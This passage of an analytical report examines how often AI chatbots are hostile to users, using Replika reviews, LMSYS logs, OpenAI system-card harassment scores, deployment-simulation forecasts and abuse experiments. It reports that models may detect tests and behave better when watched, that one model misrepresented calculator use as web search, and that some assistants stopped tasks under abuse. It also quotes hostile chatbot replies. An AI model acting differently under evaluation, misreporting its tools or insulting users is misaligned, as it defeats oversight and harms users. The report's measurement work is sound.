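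Some of the dialogues contain hostile replies. In one, a user swore at the chatbot, which demanded in capital letters to know what the user's problem was. Chu and colleagues say that users overwhelmingly started the harmful exchanges, but their harassment counts are less clear. In the first turn, 827 users and 679 chatbots crossed the threshold, but over the first four turns combined, the chatbots' total was higher, at 2,339 to 1,947. Most screenshots show only about five turns, so whoever seems to have started a quarrel may have been responding to an earlier message that isn't shown.

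Reviews of Replika offer a longer record of complaints. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, gathered 154,315 English reviews from the Google Play Store, dated September 2017 to October 2023. They removed very short and long reviews and kept the 35,105 that a program classified as negative. GPT-3.5 identified 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment by the app. Two people checked them and rejected 240, leaving 800, or 2.3% of the negative reviews and about 0.5% of the original collection.

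Both percentages are shares of reviews, so they don't measure how likely a Replika user is to encounter the behaviour. The true number of complaints may be higher, because the researchers checked only the reviews that GPT-3.5 had selected and had already excluded the longest ones, where people might describe an incident in detail.

These complaints are about unwanted sexual advances, and few would resemble Bing's insults. The clearest overlap with hostile replies is in the 177 reviews that described persistent misbehaviour, where the chatbot typically carried on after the user objected, which is demeaning even when the words are affectionate. Another 93 reviews concerned seductive marketing, such as flirtation that led toward a paid subscription. Luka, the company behind Replika, could have ended that by changing its sales methods, without improving its safety training. The reviews stop in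 October 2023, so they can't show whether the app improved afterwards.

Comment Robert is a chatbot run by the Chinese social network Weibo that replies to users' posts unprompted. It became popular in early 2024, and people it had replied to formed a community called the Robert Victims Alliance, where they shared its replies. In *Is AI mingling or bullying me?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,946 submissions from 2024.

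The researchers scored Robert's replies with Google's Perspective API, another toxicity classifier, and found low average scores for toxicity and insults. They then read a sample of the replies, focusing on cases where the user had been upset, and found hostility that the classifier had missed. In the worst example they give, Robert made a light-hearted joke that encouraged a user to self-harm. In others, it kept posting exaggerated praise under ordinary posts until the recipients felt mocked.

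Chen and colleagues don't report how many such replies they found, so the miss rate is unknown. Their sample also came from people who had joined a group for Robert's "victims", partly as a joke, and who were more likely than most to submit odd or harsh comments. Still, a single clear example shows that a reply can be cruel without containing any word that a classifier associates with cruelty. The same was true of several of Bing's best-known lines. "You have not been a good user", for example, contains no insult or threat in the usual sense, and a classifier might well have rated it harmless.

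### How much toxic text is hostile to the user

The audit by Zeng and colleagues can be used to estimate how often messages labelled as harassment are hostile towards the assistant. It covered users' messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, not the replies. OpenAI's classifier had flagged 16,484 of these messages for harassment or hate. Zeng and colleagues also searched the same messages for word patterns that suggest abuse or pressure aimed at the assistant, such as second-person insults.

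The pattern search also matched 3,240 of the flagged messages, and in a sample of these, 35% were hostile to the assistant. For the remaining 13,244 they checked a sample of 223 and found that only 18, or 8.1%, were aimed at the assistant. Combining the two groups gives:

- Flagged by both methods: 3,240 × 35% ≈ 1,130
- Flagged only by OpenAI's classifier: 13,244 × 8.1% ≈ 1,070

That is about 2,200 of 16,484 messages, or 13%. Even among messages flagged specifically for harassment or hate, roughly seven in eight were not attacks on the assistant. A language model made most of the judgments, but one of the researchers rechecked 22 of the messages flagged only by OpenAI's classifier, without seeing the model's answers, and agreed with the model every time.

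Many of the other messages asked the model for toxic text. In a common template, the user told the model to speak as a member of some group and say something toxic. Other users asked for racist stories or jokes. When a model complied, its reply would probably have been labeled harassment too. Under the definitions used here, such replies are requested hostility, mostly directed at third parties.

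No comparable audit exists for assistants' replies in these logs. The proportion could be lower than 13%, because an assistant is probably less likely than a frustrated user to attack the other side, and more of its toxic text is written at the user's request. As a rough illustration, 81 of the 17,123 conversations with GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-2 in LMSYS-Chat-1M had a reply flagged for harassment. If 13% of those replies were hostile to the user, that would be about 11 conversations, or 6 in 10,000, on a website where many visitors were trying to make models misbehave. Reading the 81 conversations would take an afternoon and reveal more about hostile replies than the flag rate for the whole million.

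Missed cases are harder to correct than false positives, because someone would have to read a very large number of harmless unflagged replies to find the rare hostile ones. A human reader checked 29 messages that neither method had flagged and found 4 missed cases.

The bias in the flag rate probably changes over time, which makes it an unreliable guide to the trend in hostile replies. Developers have changed their rules on sexual content, the largest category of flagged text, and this moves the flag rate for reasons unrelated to hostility. Many developers also use toxicity classifiers to filter training data or block replies, so the words that classifiers detect are the most likely to disappear from a model's output, while contempt in polite language is more likely to remain. The flag rate would then fall faster than the rate of hostile replies, and a company that tracked only the flag rate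 would overestimate how much its assistant had improved.

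## Developers' refusal tests, red-team results and estimates from live traffic

In public logs, a change in the toxicity rate can come from the models or from their users. Developers can separate the two by giving an old model and a new one the same prompts and comparing the replies. They publish many of the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's cards for 2025 and 2026 include scores for harassment, and in 2026 the company also published harassment rates from real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.4 did slightly better than GPT-5 on the test, but its harassment rate in live use was twice GPT-5's.

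### How a refusal test works

In each conversation of a refusal test, someone asks for content that the developer forbids, such as a threatening message or instructions for a crime. The model being tested writes the next reply, and a second model grades it as safe or unsafe under the developer's policy. OpenAI calls the share of replies that don't break the policy "not_unsafe", so a score of 0.80 means that a fifth of the replies contained forbidden content. A harmless partial answer also counts as safe, so a model can pass without refusing outright.

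ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a web browser, scored a perfect 1.000 on OpenAI's original set of requests in six of the eight categories listed in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). OpenAI wrote that the set no longer gave a useful signal of progress and that it would soon stop publishing the results.

The replacement, Production Benchmarks, uses multilingual conversations that resemble real ChatGPT use and usually run to many turns. OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models were handling badly, and its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic".

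Choosing prompts this way can make newer models look better than they are. Suppose two models each mishandle a different 1% of prompts. A test built from the older model's failures would make the newer one look far better, even though the two are equally good. OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in one test in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to score lower than Astra on that test because the test's designers had written the prompts to defeat earlier models.

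### Harassment scores across the system cards

On the harder set, the score for "harassment/threatening" rose from 0.672 for o3, an earlier reasoning model, to 0.803 for ChatGPT agent, so the share of failures fell from about 33% to 20%. Both scores come from the ChatGPT agent card.

Later cards extended the comparison to other models. "Thinking" models reason at length before answering, while "Instant" models reply immediately. Each row of the table compares models from the same card.

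| Card | Models | Harassment score |
|---|---|---|
| Jul 2025 | o3 → ChatGPT agent | 0.672 → 0.803 |
| Oct 2025 | GPT-5, August version → October version | 0.653 → 0.706 |
| Nov 2025 | GPT-5 Thinking → GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.815 → 0.747 |
| Nov 2025 | GPT-5 Instant, August → October → GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.683 → 0.745 → 0.836 |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.1 → GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 (all Thinking) | 0.706 → 0.810 → 0.790 |
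| Apr 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking → GPT-5.5 | 0.790 → 0.822 |

Most of the steps are upward, but not all. OpenAI described the change in GPT-5.1 Thinking as "light regressions" on harassment, hateful language and sexual content, and said it was working on improvements. The model's failure rate on harassment rose from 18.5% to 25.3%, an increase of more than a third. GPT-5.1 Instant improved at the same time. The small drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 may be noise, since OpenAI called the two models generally on par and listed significant changes only for non-violent crime and self-harm.

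Reading down the table instead of across it is misleading because a model's score can change from one card to the next. The October version of GPT-5 scored 0.706 in OpenAI's October 2025 card, and what appears to be the same model scored 0.745 in the November card. GPT-5.1 Thinking's score fell from 0.747 in the November card to 0.706 in the March card. Its score for non-violent crime rose from 0.837 in the March card to 0.990 in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published seven weeks later.

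OpenAI attributes such jumps to updates it makes to models after release and to changes in its policies, graders and test sets. It therefore warns in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that readers should generally not compare the card's table with scores from earlier cards. In *GPT-5.6*, the AI commentator thezvi complained that many of the measurements were incompatible with past cards, which makes it hard to tell whether a score is good.

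For readers who ignore the warning, the trend depends on which model they start from. The share of failures nearly halved in nine months from o3's score of 0.672 to GPT-5.5's 0.822. But ChatGPT agent scored 0.803 in the same system card as o3, and the share of failures barely changed between it and GPT-5.5.

OpenAI introduced the harder set more than two years after Bing's outbursts, so these scores can't show how much assistants improved between 2023 and mid-2025. The older set covers earlier models but had stopped distinguishing good models from better ones. OpenAI could run its 2023 models on the harder set, but they might get misleading scores because the set was built from the weaknesses of 2025 models.

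### How the harassment score disappeared

In July 2026, OpenAI stopped scoring harassment separately. It said in the GPT-5.6 card that it was merging the "hate" and "harassment" tests because they overlapped. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, scored 0.982 on the merged test, and the two smaller models each scored 1.000.

The merged test may contain few of the old harassment prompts. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 score 0.808, 0.927 and 0.943 on it, the same scores they got for hate alone in April. Their April harassment scores were much lower, at 0.706, 0.810 and 0.790. Pooling the two sets of prompts should have produced scores between the old ones. OpenAI may have kept the hate set and dropped the harassment set, or it may not have rescored the older models. Either way, the jump from 0.822 for harassment in April to 0.982 for the merged category in July is not an improvement in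 behaviour.

A model's score can depend heavily on how its responses are marked. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 for hate in April, but OpenAI found that the failures came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows. In July the model scored 1.000.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for the versions released in August, gives hate scores of 0.982 for Sol and 0.965 for Luna, again with no separate figure for harassment. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on every safety evaluation. Sol's hate score left little room for improvement, so scores on the replacement test were also close to the maximum a year after its introduction.

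### What red teams look for

In red-teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave, often through jailbreaks. In OpenAI's March 2026 card, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 withstood such attacks much better than GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, including some from human red-teamers.

These efforts concentrate on severe harms rather than embarrassments such as a model calling someone an idiot. OpenAI's human red-teamers tested ChatGPT agent for biological risks and for malicious instructions hidden in web pages. For GPT-5.6, the company used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for jailbreaks that work on almost any request. Astra's fixed set of attacks covers biology, violence and cybersecurity.

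The scores also can't be converted into everyday failure rates for users who aren't attacking the model. In one of the tests, OpenAI gives an attacker multiple attempts, and the model passes only if it behaves safely in all of them. A model with an independent 1% chance of failing each attempt would pass a test of 100 attempts about 37% of the time, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Resistance to jailbreaks is still relevant to some viral cases. Copilot's demands for worship in 2024 came from a prompt that users passed around, and a more robust model might not have complied. But a model can resist known jailbreaks and still often write abuse. The ChatGPT agent card includes a test that adds known jailbreaks to requests for abuse, disinformation and hate, and o3 scored 0.997 on it. The same model failed a third of the harassment conversations in the harder set, which are more natural than the jailbreak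 prompts.

### Abuse on request and abuse of the user

Refusal tests mostly measure whether a model writes abusive text when someone asks for it. OpenAI describes them as checking that the model "does not comply with requests" for forbidden content. Vidhay Reddy received a hostile reply after asking Gemini about retirement income, and Jianghan received one after asking Yuanbao to fix an emoji feature. Their conversations don't resemble these tests because neither user had asked for abuse.

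A model can show either kind of behaviour without the other. A model that wrote abusive messages about anyone's ex-husband on request, but was otherwise courteous, would do badly on the test without ever insulting its user. Another model would get a perfect score if it refused every such request, even if it was hostile to a user who kept correcting its code.

Scores can also change because a developer changes which requests its model is allowed to answer. A developer that thinks its model refuses too many harmless jokes might train it to be more permissive, and some borderline abuse would probably get through. OpenAI now measures excessive refusals alongside unsafe replies, and says that GPT-6 Astra improved on both. Measuring both makes it harder for a company to score well by refusing everything, but it doesn't make the test a better measure of hostility toward users.

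Refusal scores could still be a useful proxy for how rarely a model is hostile unprompted, if both behaviours depend on the same training. A model learns from examples and ratings that a good reply is not abusive, and it may apply that lesson whether or not the user asked for abuse.

OpenAI's live data offer some support for the idea that abusive writing is a single tendency. Across three successive model changes, the rates of hateful and harassing replies in ChatGPT both rose, then fell, then rose again. Help with violent crime moved in the opposite direction each time, so training doesn't simply make a model safer or less safe overall. The pattern may not extend to abuse of the user, which these data don't include as a separate category.

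A large improvement in refusals therefore probably comes with some reduction in unprovoked hostility, but nobody can calculate how much. A better test would check every reply in a long, ordinary conversation for hostility to the user. OpenAI already runs similar tests, in which a simulated user talks to the model over many rounds and a grader checks every reply. They cover mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, but not harassment.

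### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has also developed a method that estimates how often a new model will misbehave in everyday use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call it deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. The researchers draw a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations and remove information that identifies the users. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
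2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Graders count the known kinds, such as harassment or lying about tools. The share of replies in each category becomes the forecast.
5. After release, the researchers apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and check the forecast.

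The main advantage over a refusal test is that the prompts are typical. Most users in the sample, like most real users, ask for a recipe or help with an essay, so the sample could include a hostile reply to an innocent question.

Realistic conversations also make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested, and it may behave better than usual when it does. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from conventional tests. It classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a similar figure, 5.1%, for simulated conversations. The harassment prompts in the refusal test also come from real use, so they may be less recognisable as tests than the exams and coding problems in this comparison.

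Newer models may be better at detecting tests. When OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs of treating 8.83% of them as possible tests, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic.

### The forecast for GPT-5.4

Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of its outputs would comply with the company's harassment policy, which means about 1 in 2,100 would violate it. The estimate covers the model alone, and OpenAI expected the actual violation rate to be lower because classifiers and other safeguards would stop some violations.

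Williams and colleagues define the category as abusive, hostile or threatening content "directed at a person or group", apart from hate speech against protected groups. It includes an assistant insulting its user, but also a threatening letter the user asked it to write to a landlord, or a cruel joke about a celebrity. It excludes some of the behavior that made Bing notorious. A chatbot telling a married man to leave his wife for it would fit better under "emotional reliance", which covers manipulation and encouraging unhealthy dependence.

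A rough calculation suggests that most of the violations are not insults to the user. People sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. If 46.6 of every 100,000 replies broke the harassment policy, there would be more than a million violations a day. The rate applies only to Thinking models, so the true total could be quite different. But if even 1% of a million violations were attacks on the user, ChatGPT would insult 10,000 people a day, and it has had no viral case since 2024. Abuse of third parties that the user asked for would not attract the same attention, because the person reading it wanted it.

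### What happened in live traffic

Williams and colleagues graded a sample of real conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release and found 63.4 violations per 100,000 replies, or about 1 in 1,600. That was 36% above the March forecast, although OpenAI had expected the rate to be lower than forecast. In April, after the release but before looking at the results, the researchers revised the forecast to 36.5 per 100,000, which was further off.

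The appendix to their paper has the corresponding figures for earlier models. It also has refusal-test results for all four models, with GPT-5 rescored to account for changes in the graders.

| Model (Thinking) | Period of live sample | Failures on the harassment test | Simulated forecast per 100,000 replies | Live rate per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Aug–Nov 2025 | 24.1% | None | 32.0 |
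| GPT-5.1 | Nov–Dec 2025 | 29.4% | 38.6 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025–Jan 2026 | 19.0% | 29.2 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 21.0% | 36.5 | 63.4 |

The live rate roughly doubled in about seven months, and chance is an unlikely explanation. The rates correspond to about 64 flagged replies in about 200,000 sampled conversations for GPT-5 and about 440 in about 700,000 for GPT-5.4. The difference between the two rates is about six times its standard error.

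The refusal test correctly showed harassment rising with GPT-5.1, falling with GPT-5.2 and rising again with GPT-5.4. But it showed GPT-5.4 as slightly better than GPT-5 overall, so a company that relied on it would have concluded that the problem had shrunk, when the live rate had doubled.

Test and live-traffic results also disagree on emotional reliance. On OpenAI's test with simulated users, GPT-5.4 scored 0.985 against GPT-5.2's 0.953, so the share of bad replies fell by about two thirds. In live traffic, the rate rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000 replies. Both results could be correct, because the test measures replies to deliberately difficult users, but only the live rate describes what ordinary users received.

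The models themselves may not have become twice as prone to harassment. People may have asked for more abusive text, or OpenAI may have changed the instructions that accompany every conversation. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under a single model than when a new model arrived. The grading could also be biased. The graders were versions of GPT-5 Thinking, and a model might grade its own style of writing more leniently than its successors', though this is speculative.

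The simulations give both models the same conversations, which helps to separate the effect of the model from the effect of its users. On replayed GPT-5 conversations, moving to GPT-5.1 raised the harassment rate from 27.5 to 38.6, an increase of 40%, while the live rate rose by 120%. So the new model probably caused part of the live rise, and the rest came from changes in use, other changes to the product, or errors in the simulation.

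None of this shows that ChatGPT insulted its users more often. If users had asked for nearly all the flagged abuse, the rate could have doubled because the model became more willing to write it, even if it treated users as politely as before. OpenAI could check this by sorting the roughly 440 flagged GPT-5.4 replies by whom they attacked. The published figures are evidence against steady improvement in harassment as OpenAI defines it, but they provide little evidence about hostility toward users.

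These rates aren't comparable with those in the public logs from 2023 either. In the LMSYS-Chat-1M log, about 0.47% of conversations with GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-2 had a reply flagged for harassment, roughly seven and a half times GPT-5.4's live rate. But that figure counts conversations rather than replies, and it comes from a different classifier and very different users.

### How accurate the forecasts are

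Deployment simulation predicts large changes better than refusal tests do. Williams and colleagues looked at every category whose live rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 when a new model arrived. In the categories that both methods covered, simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the tests with difficult prompts.

Those percentages represent 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13. Three of the refusal tests' six misses concern extremism, where every model scored perfectly, so the tests predicted no change and the researchers counted that as wrong. Without those three cases, simulation was right in 9 out of 10 and the refusal tests in 7. When the smaller changes are included, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the refusal tests in 16. Simulation still looks better in both comparisons, but by a smaller margin.

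For harassment alone, the ranking is reversed. The refusal test got the direction of change right all three times, while simulation missed the small rise from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. Three cases are too few to conclude much. But simulation also underestimated the harassment rate every time, with estimates of 52% to 58% of the live figure. An error that consistent suggests a bias in the replay process, which OpenAI could correct for.

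OpenAI reports that the typical forecast across all 20 categories was off by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, in forecasting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the replay system and the real product, and have since changed the replay system.

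They also compared simulation with the simplest forecast, that the new model would behave like the old one. Simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories but had no overall advantage. For harassment in GPT-5.4, the simple forecast would have done better, giving 56.0 against a true rate of 63.4. The simple forecast works well when rates change little, but simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

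Like the refusal scores, the published forecasts don't form a trend. OpenAI's forecasts for harassment were 46.6 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, about 56 for GPT-5.5, and 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI substantially changed its forecasting system, which it had called experimental, before making the last forecast, so the 85% drop from GPT-5.5 may not reflect a change in the models. When it ran both models through the same version of the system, it found about the same amount of forbidden content from each. The only significant differences in GPT-5.6 Sol were an increase in sexual content and a decrease in bad replies about mental health.

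### What simulation would miss

OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a hostile reply half as common as that would still occur about 6,000 times a day. Gemini's message to Reddy may have been far rarer than that. The broad harassment category is common enough to measure, but unprovoked hostility within it may not be.

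Simulation also stops after a single reply. The earlier part of each conversation comes from the old model, which was presumably polite most of the time, so the new model usually starts from a friendly exchange. A model that turned hostile over many turns, as Bing's did, might look fine in simulation because it would never have to respond to a conversation containing its own hostile replies. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in their forecasts. This is somewhat reassuring, but they were predicting the behaviour of models that rarely escalate, and Bing's behaviour would have been much harder to predict.

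The sample is also limited to people who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and it excludes temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. People may be more likely to keep their angriest or most personal conversations out of such a sample.

These figures come from OpenAI, and the viral episodes from 2024 to 2026 involved other companies' chatbots. Microsoft's chatbot has used OpenAI's models, but with Microsoft's own instructions and filters. OpenAI's scores can't show whether Google, xAI or Tencent reduced hostile replies. Each company also writes its own policies and chooses its own prompts and graders, so a harassment score of 0.9 from Google would not show that Gemini was politer than a ChatGPT model with 0.8. Comparing companies would require giving all their models the same conversations and grading the replies in the same way, which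 outsiders can attempt with public logs.

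## Experiments that expose assistants to hostile users

Researchers outside the companies can also choose the hostile messages themselves and record how an assistant replies. They did this at length in two experiments from 2026. In one, ChatGPT produced insults and a threat to damage a car. In the other, eight models objected, paused, left or carried on working. Much of the difference probably comes from what the researchers asked the models to do.

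### ChatGPT in a car-park argument

In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, Tantucci and Culpeper (2026) tested ChatGPT on five real arguments over parking. This is the Lancaster University experiment that the OECD's monitor lists as a hazard. They transcribed the arguments from YouTube clips that the uploaders had labelled rude or nasty. For each turn, they gave ChatGPT the argument so far and asked for "the most plausible response" by one speaker to another. They also asked it to explain each reply.

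ChatGPT was therefore writing lines for a character. Its insults were aimed at the drivers and passers-by in the transcripts, and nobody had insulted ChatGPT itself. This is closer to requested hostility than to a provoked outburst, although the researchers asked for a plausible reply, not a rude one.

They scored every turn, human or ChatGPT's, with a formula:

impoliteness = 2 × impolite constructions + impolite words + 1 for addressing "you" + length

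Before length is counted, "Idiot!" scores 3, because it is an impolite word and also a stock form of insult. Adding a swear word in front raises the score to 4, and adding "you" as well raises it to 5. Length is the number of words, rescaled so that an average turn scores zero. Tantucci and Culpeper coded ChatGPT's replies by hand and recorded sarcasm and other implied rudeness separately, so it doesn't raise the score.

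The table gives the estimates from Tantucci and Culpeper's statistical models.

| Measure | ChatGPT | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average impoliteness score per turn | 1.04 | 1.57 |
| Impolite words per turn | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Turns with sarcasm or other implied rudeness | 27% | 9% |

The people were ruder overall than ChatGPT, but Lancaster University's press announcement, *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*, left this out. The true gap may be smaller than the scores suggest, since ChatGPT relied much more on sarcasm. In one dispute, a passer-by swore at a driver who had taken a parking space reserved for people with children. ChatGPT's version of the passer-by's reply was "I'm just pointing it out—it's called being considerate".

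ChatGPT's score rose by about 0.08 points per turn, or 1.2 points over 15 turns, which is roughly the effect of one extra impolite word. The size of the rise is very uncertain, since the 95% interval over 15 turns runs from about 0.15 to 2.1 points. The worst replies included "you speccy little gobshite" and a threat to key someone's car.

Tantucci and Culpeper concluded that the memory of a hostile conversation can override the model's safeguards. But human arguments of this kind tend to get ruder as they go on, so a plausible later reply would be ruder even if the length of the conversation had no effect. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to put the same insult near the start of one argument and near the end of another.

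A real driver in the same dispute had threatened to smash a man's glasses into his face, so the threat to the car was not the clearest case of ChatGPT being more hostile than the humans. Tantucci and Culpeper analysed a milder case in detail. The real woman joined the argument by saying "Excuse me" and asking the man to move. ChatGPT had her say, "Jesus, get a grip — it's a parking space, not a war zone," and then tell him that he didn't own the car park. ChatGPT guessed badly how one woman would behave, which is hardly evidence that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge", as Lancaster University put it.

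The model was also old by the time the paper came out. Tantucci and Culpeper call it ChatGPT 4.0, but it was probably GPT-4o, because the version number they give, 1.2025.203, looks like an app version from July 2025. They noted that version 5 was already out when they wrote. The university's repository received the accepted paper on 28 April 2026, when OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5.

In an earlier experiment that Tantucci and Culpeper cite, Quan and Chen (2025) came closer to real provocation by sending impolite prompts to ChatGPT 4.0 itself. It became less engaged than usual, but not clearly rude. If the two experiments used similar models, the role ChatGPT was playing probably explains much of the abuse in the car park.

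### Abuse in the middle of an ordinary task

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, tested assistants with simulated users who abused them directly. Each conversation began with a polite request for help with code, a factual question, a plan or a piece of writing. Over the next four messages the task stayed harmless, but the user became frustrated, then insulting, then personally abusive, and remained abusive to the end.

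They wrote eight such scripts in English and Chinese and ran each version three times, which gave 48 conversations per model. Each model also had eight conversations in which the user was frustrated throughout but never insulting. The total was 448 conversations and 2,240 replies, all from July 2026. Three other language models judged each reply by majority vote, with the name of the model that wrote it withheld.

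The table shows how often each behaviour appeared in the 48 final replies, which followed sustained abuse. One reply can count in several columns, but not as both a pause and an ending.

| Model | Set a boundary | Paused or stepped back | Ended the conversation | Did some of the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98% | 88% | 0% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 65% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75% | 6% | 0% | 79% |
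| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23% | 23% | 31% | 25% |
| Grok 4.5 | 75% | 29% | 0% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 25% | 50% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15% | 25% | 21% | 23% |
| Qwen3 Max | 38% | 35% | 27% | 33% |

Setting a boundary means objecting to the user's tone or treatment of the model. Gemini never did this in these final replies. It usually left with a line such as "Understood. I will leave the conversation here." Claude Fable 5 nearly always objected and usually stopped working, but it always offered to continue later. The pausing column is the least reliable because the judges agreed with human coders less often about pausing than about whether a model had ended the conversation.

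The table has no column for retaliation because Guey and colleagues didn't record it. If Grok had fixed the code and called the user an idiot, the reply would have counted as work on the task. They have published all the replies, so someone could check them for insults. Even if none of a model's 48 final replies contained an insult, its rate of insults under these conditions could still be as high as about 6%.

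When users were abusive, no model ended the conversation in its first three replies, but 4 of 384 fourth replies and 62 of 384 fifth replies did so. Some scripts also had a version in which the user was frustrated but not insulting. With those scripts, the models ended 11 of 96 abusive conversations and 1 of 64 frustrated ones. Insults therefore seem more likely than complaints to make a model end a conversation, though the two versions also differed in other wording.

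### The missing comparison between years

To show a trend, researchers would have to test models from different years with the same provocation. No published experiment appears to have done this with assistants from 2023 and 2026. OpenAI's refusal tests compare successive models on the same prompts, but those prompts ask for abusive text instead of provoking the model.

Guey and colleagues' results do allow a comparison over a few months. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, never ended an abusive conversation and did some of the task in 79% of its final replies. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, ended 31% of the conversations and did some of the task in 25% of its final replies. One new model can evidently change how a company's assistant handles abuse more than several years of gradual improvement might. Comparing one 2023 model with one 2026 model could therefore mislead, depending on which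 two the researchers picked.

*Gemma Needs Help* (2026) compared model families by repeatedly rejecting their answers, without insults, and scoring the frustration in their replies. Google's open model Gemma 27B showed high negative emotion in over 70% of eight-turn conversations. The share was below 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average frustration score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth.

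Gemini Flash also repeatedly criticized itself, much like the Gemini that called itself a disgrace in August 2025. This supports the idea that repeated correction can set off an outburst, at least in some models. But the researchers measured distress, and self-criticism isn't necessarily hostile to the user. They also compared different companies' models rather than older and newer models.

One analysis did compare model generations, but it examined swearing rather than replies to provocation. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) covered a report by the AI testing firm Vals. The report's author, Connor Frank, said that models swear when stuck and "mostly to themselves". Wilton (2026) wrote in *Sweary AI* that the swearing appeared in the models' working notes, not in what users received.

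The counts can mislead even as a measure of swearing. Wilton reports that one model, Inkling 2 Small, wrote the same swear word 316 times in 2,655 runs. Only 50 runs contained the word, and two that had got out of control accounted for 241 of the uses. Counting words would make this model appear to swear far more than counting runs would.

### How often users abuse assistants

The experiments supply the provocation, so they give no idea of how common it is. The best public estimate comes from Zeng and colleagues' audit of 777,453 English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, the 2023 log from a website for trying out models. Their word patterns and OpenAI's classifier together flagged about 45,000 of 1.5 million user messages for abuse or pressure, or 3.00%. Correcting each group for wrong flags, as before, gives much lower numbers:

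| Flagged by | Messages | Share that was genuine | Estimated genuine cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word patterns only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,260 |
| Both | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,130 |
| OpenAI's classifier only | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,070 |
| Total | 44,999 | | 13,460 |

That leaves 0.90% of user messages. Zeng and colleagues call this "mistreatment" because much of it is not insulting. They say coercion or solicitation makes up about half of the genuine matches from the word patterns. Going by their figures for each category, the share seems to be more than half, since jailbreak attempts make up 0.35% of messages after correction and sexual coercion 0.32%. Insults, threats and swearing at the assistant probably make up 0.2% to 0.5%.

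Zeng and colleagues warn against treating a rate from this testing site as typical of deployed assistants. The rate also excludes abuse that neither method detected.

In the audit, jailbreak attempts clustered in the first message, while insults and threats built up over a session. In 20 of 23 models, a user was more likely to be hostile just after the assistant had apologised. The apologies probably don't cause much of this hostility, since an assistant usually apologises after making a mistake, and the mistake is enough to explain the anger.

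The company Searchable published more recent figures in a report on its website. The finding Cawley relayed, that a third of US users had abused their chatbot, originally comes from this report. 葉 (2026), in *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為*, describes it as an analysis of anonymous messages from US users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other chatbots between September 2025 and September 2026. 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (2026) says there were eight million messages and that users had shared them voluntarily.

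Even if a third of users are abusive at least once a year, abusive messages could be rare. If each user sends 26 messages a week, the average for ChatGPT in mid-2025, and every message is equally likely to be abusive, about 0.03% of messages would be abusive. The true rate could be much higher, because some people swear at their chatbot every day and still count as one user each.

At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume, even 0.03% would come to about 750,000 abusive messages a day.

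Surveys can't settle how often users are hostile either, because the results depend on the question. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* reported a Tidio survey in which most people admitted cursing at a chatbot at least once. When Talker Research asked 2,000 people how they usually approach AI and automated services, only 7% chose "sometimes impolite".

Searchable's figures on causes are consistent with the audit. According to 葉, 52% of the hostile messages followed a failure such as a wrong answer, an ignored instruction or a misunderstood request, and another 8% followed a refusal or a lecture. A better assistant would therefore receive less abuse, and might produce fewer hostile replies even if it were just as likely to respond to abuse with hostility.

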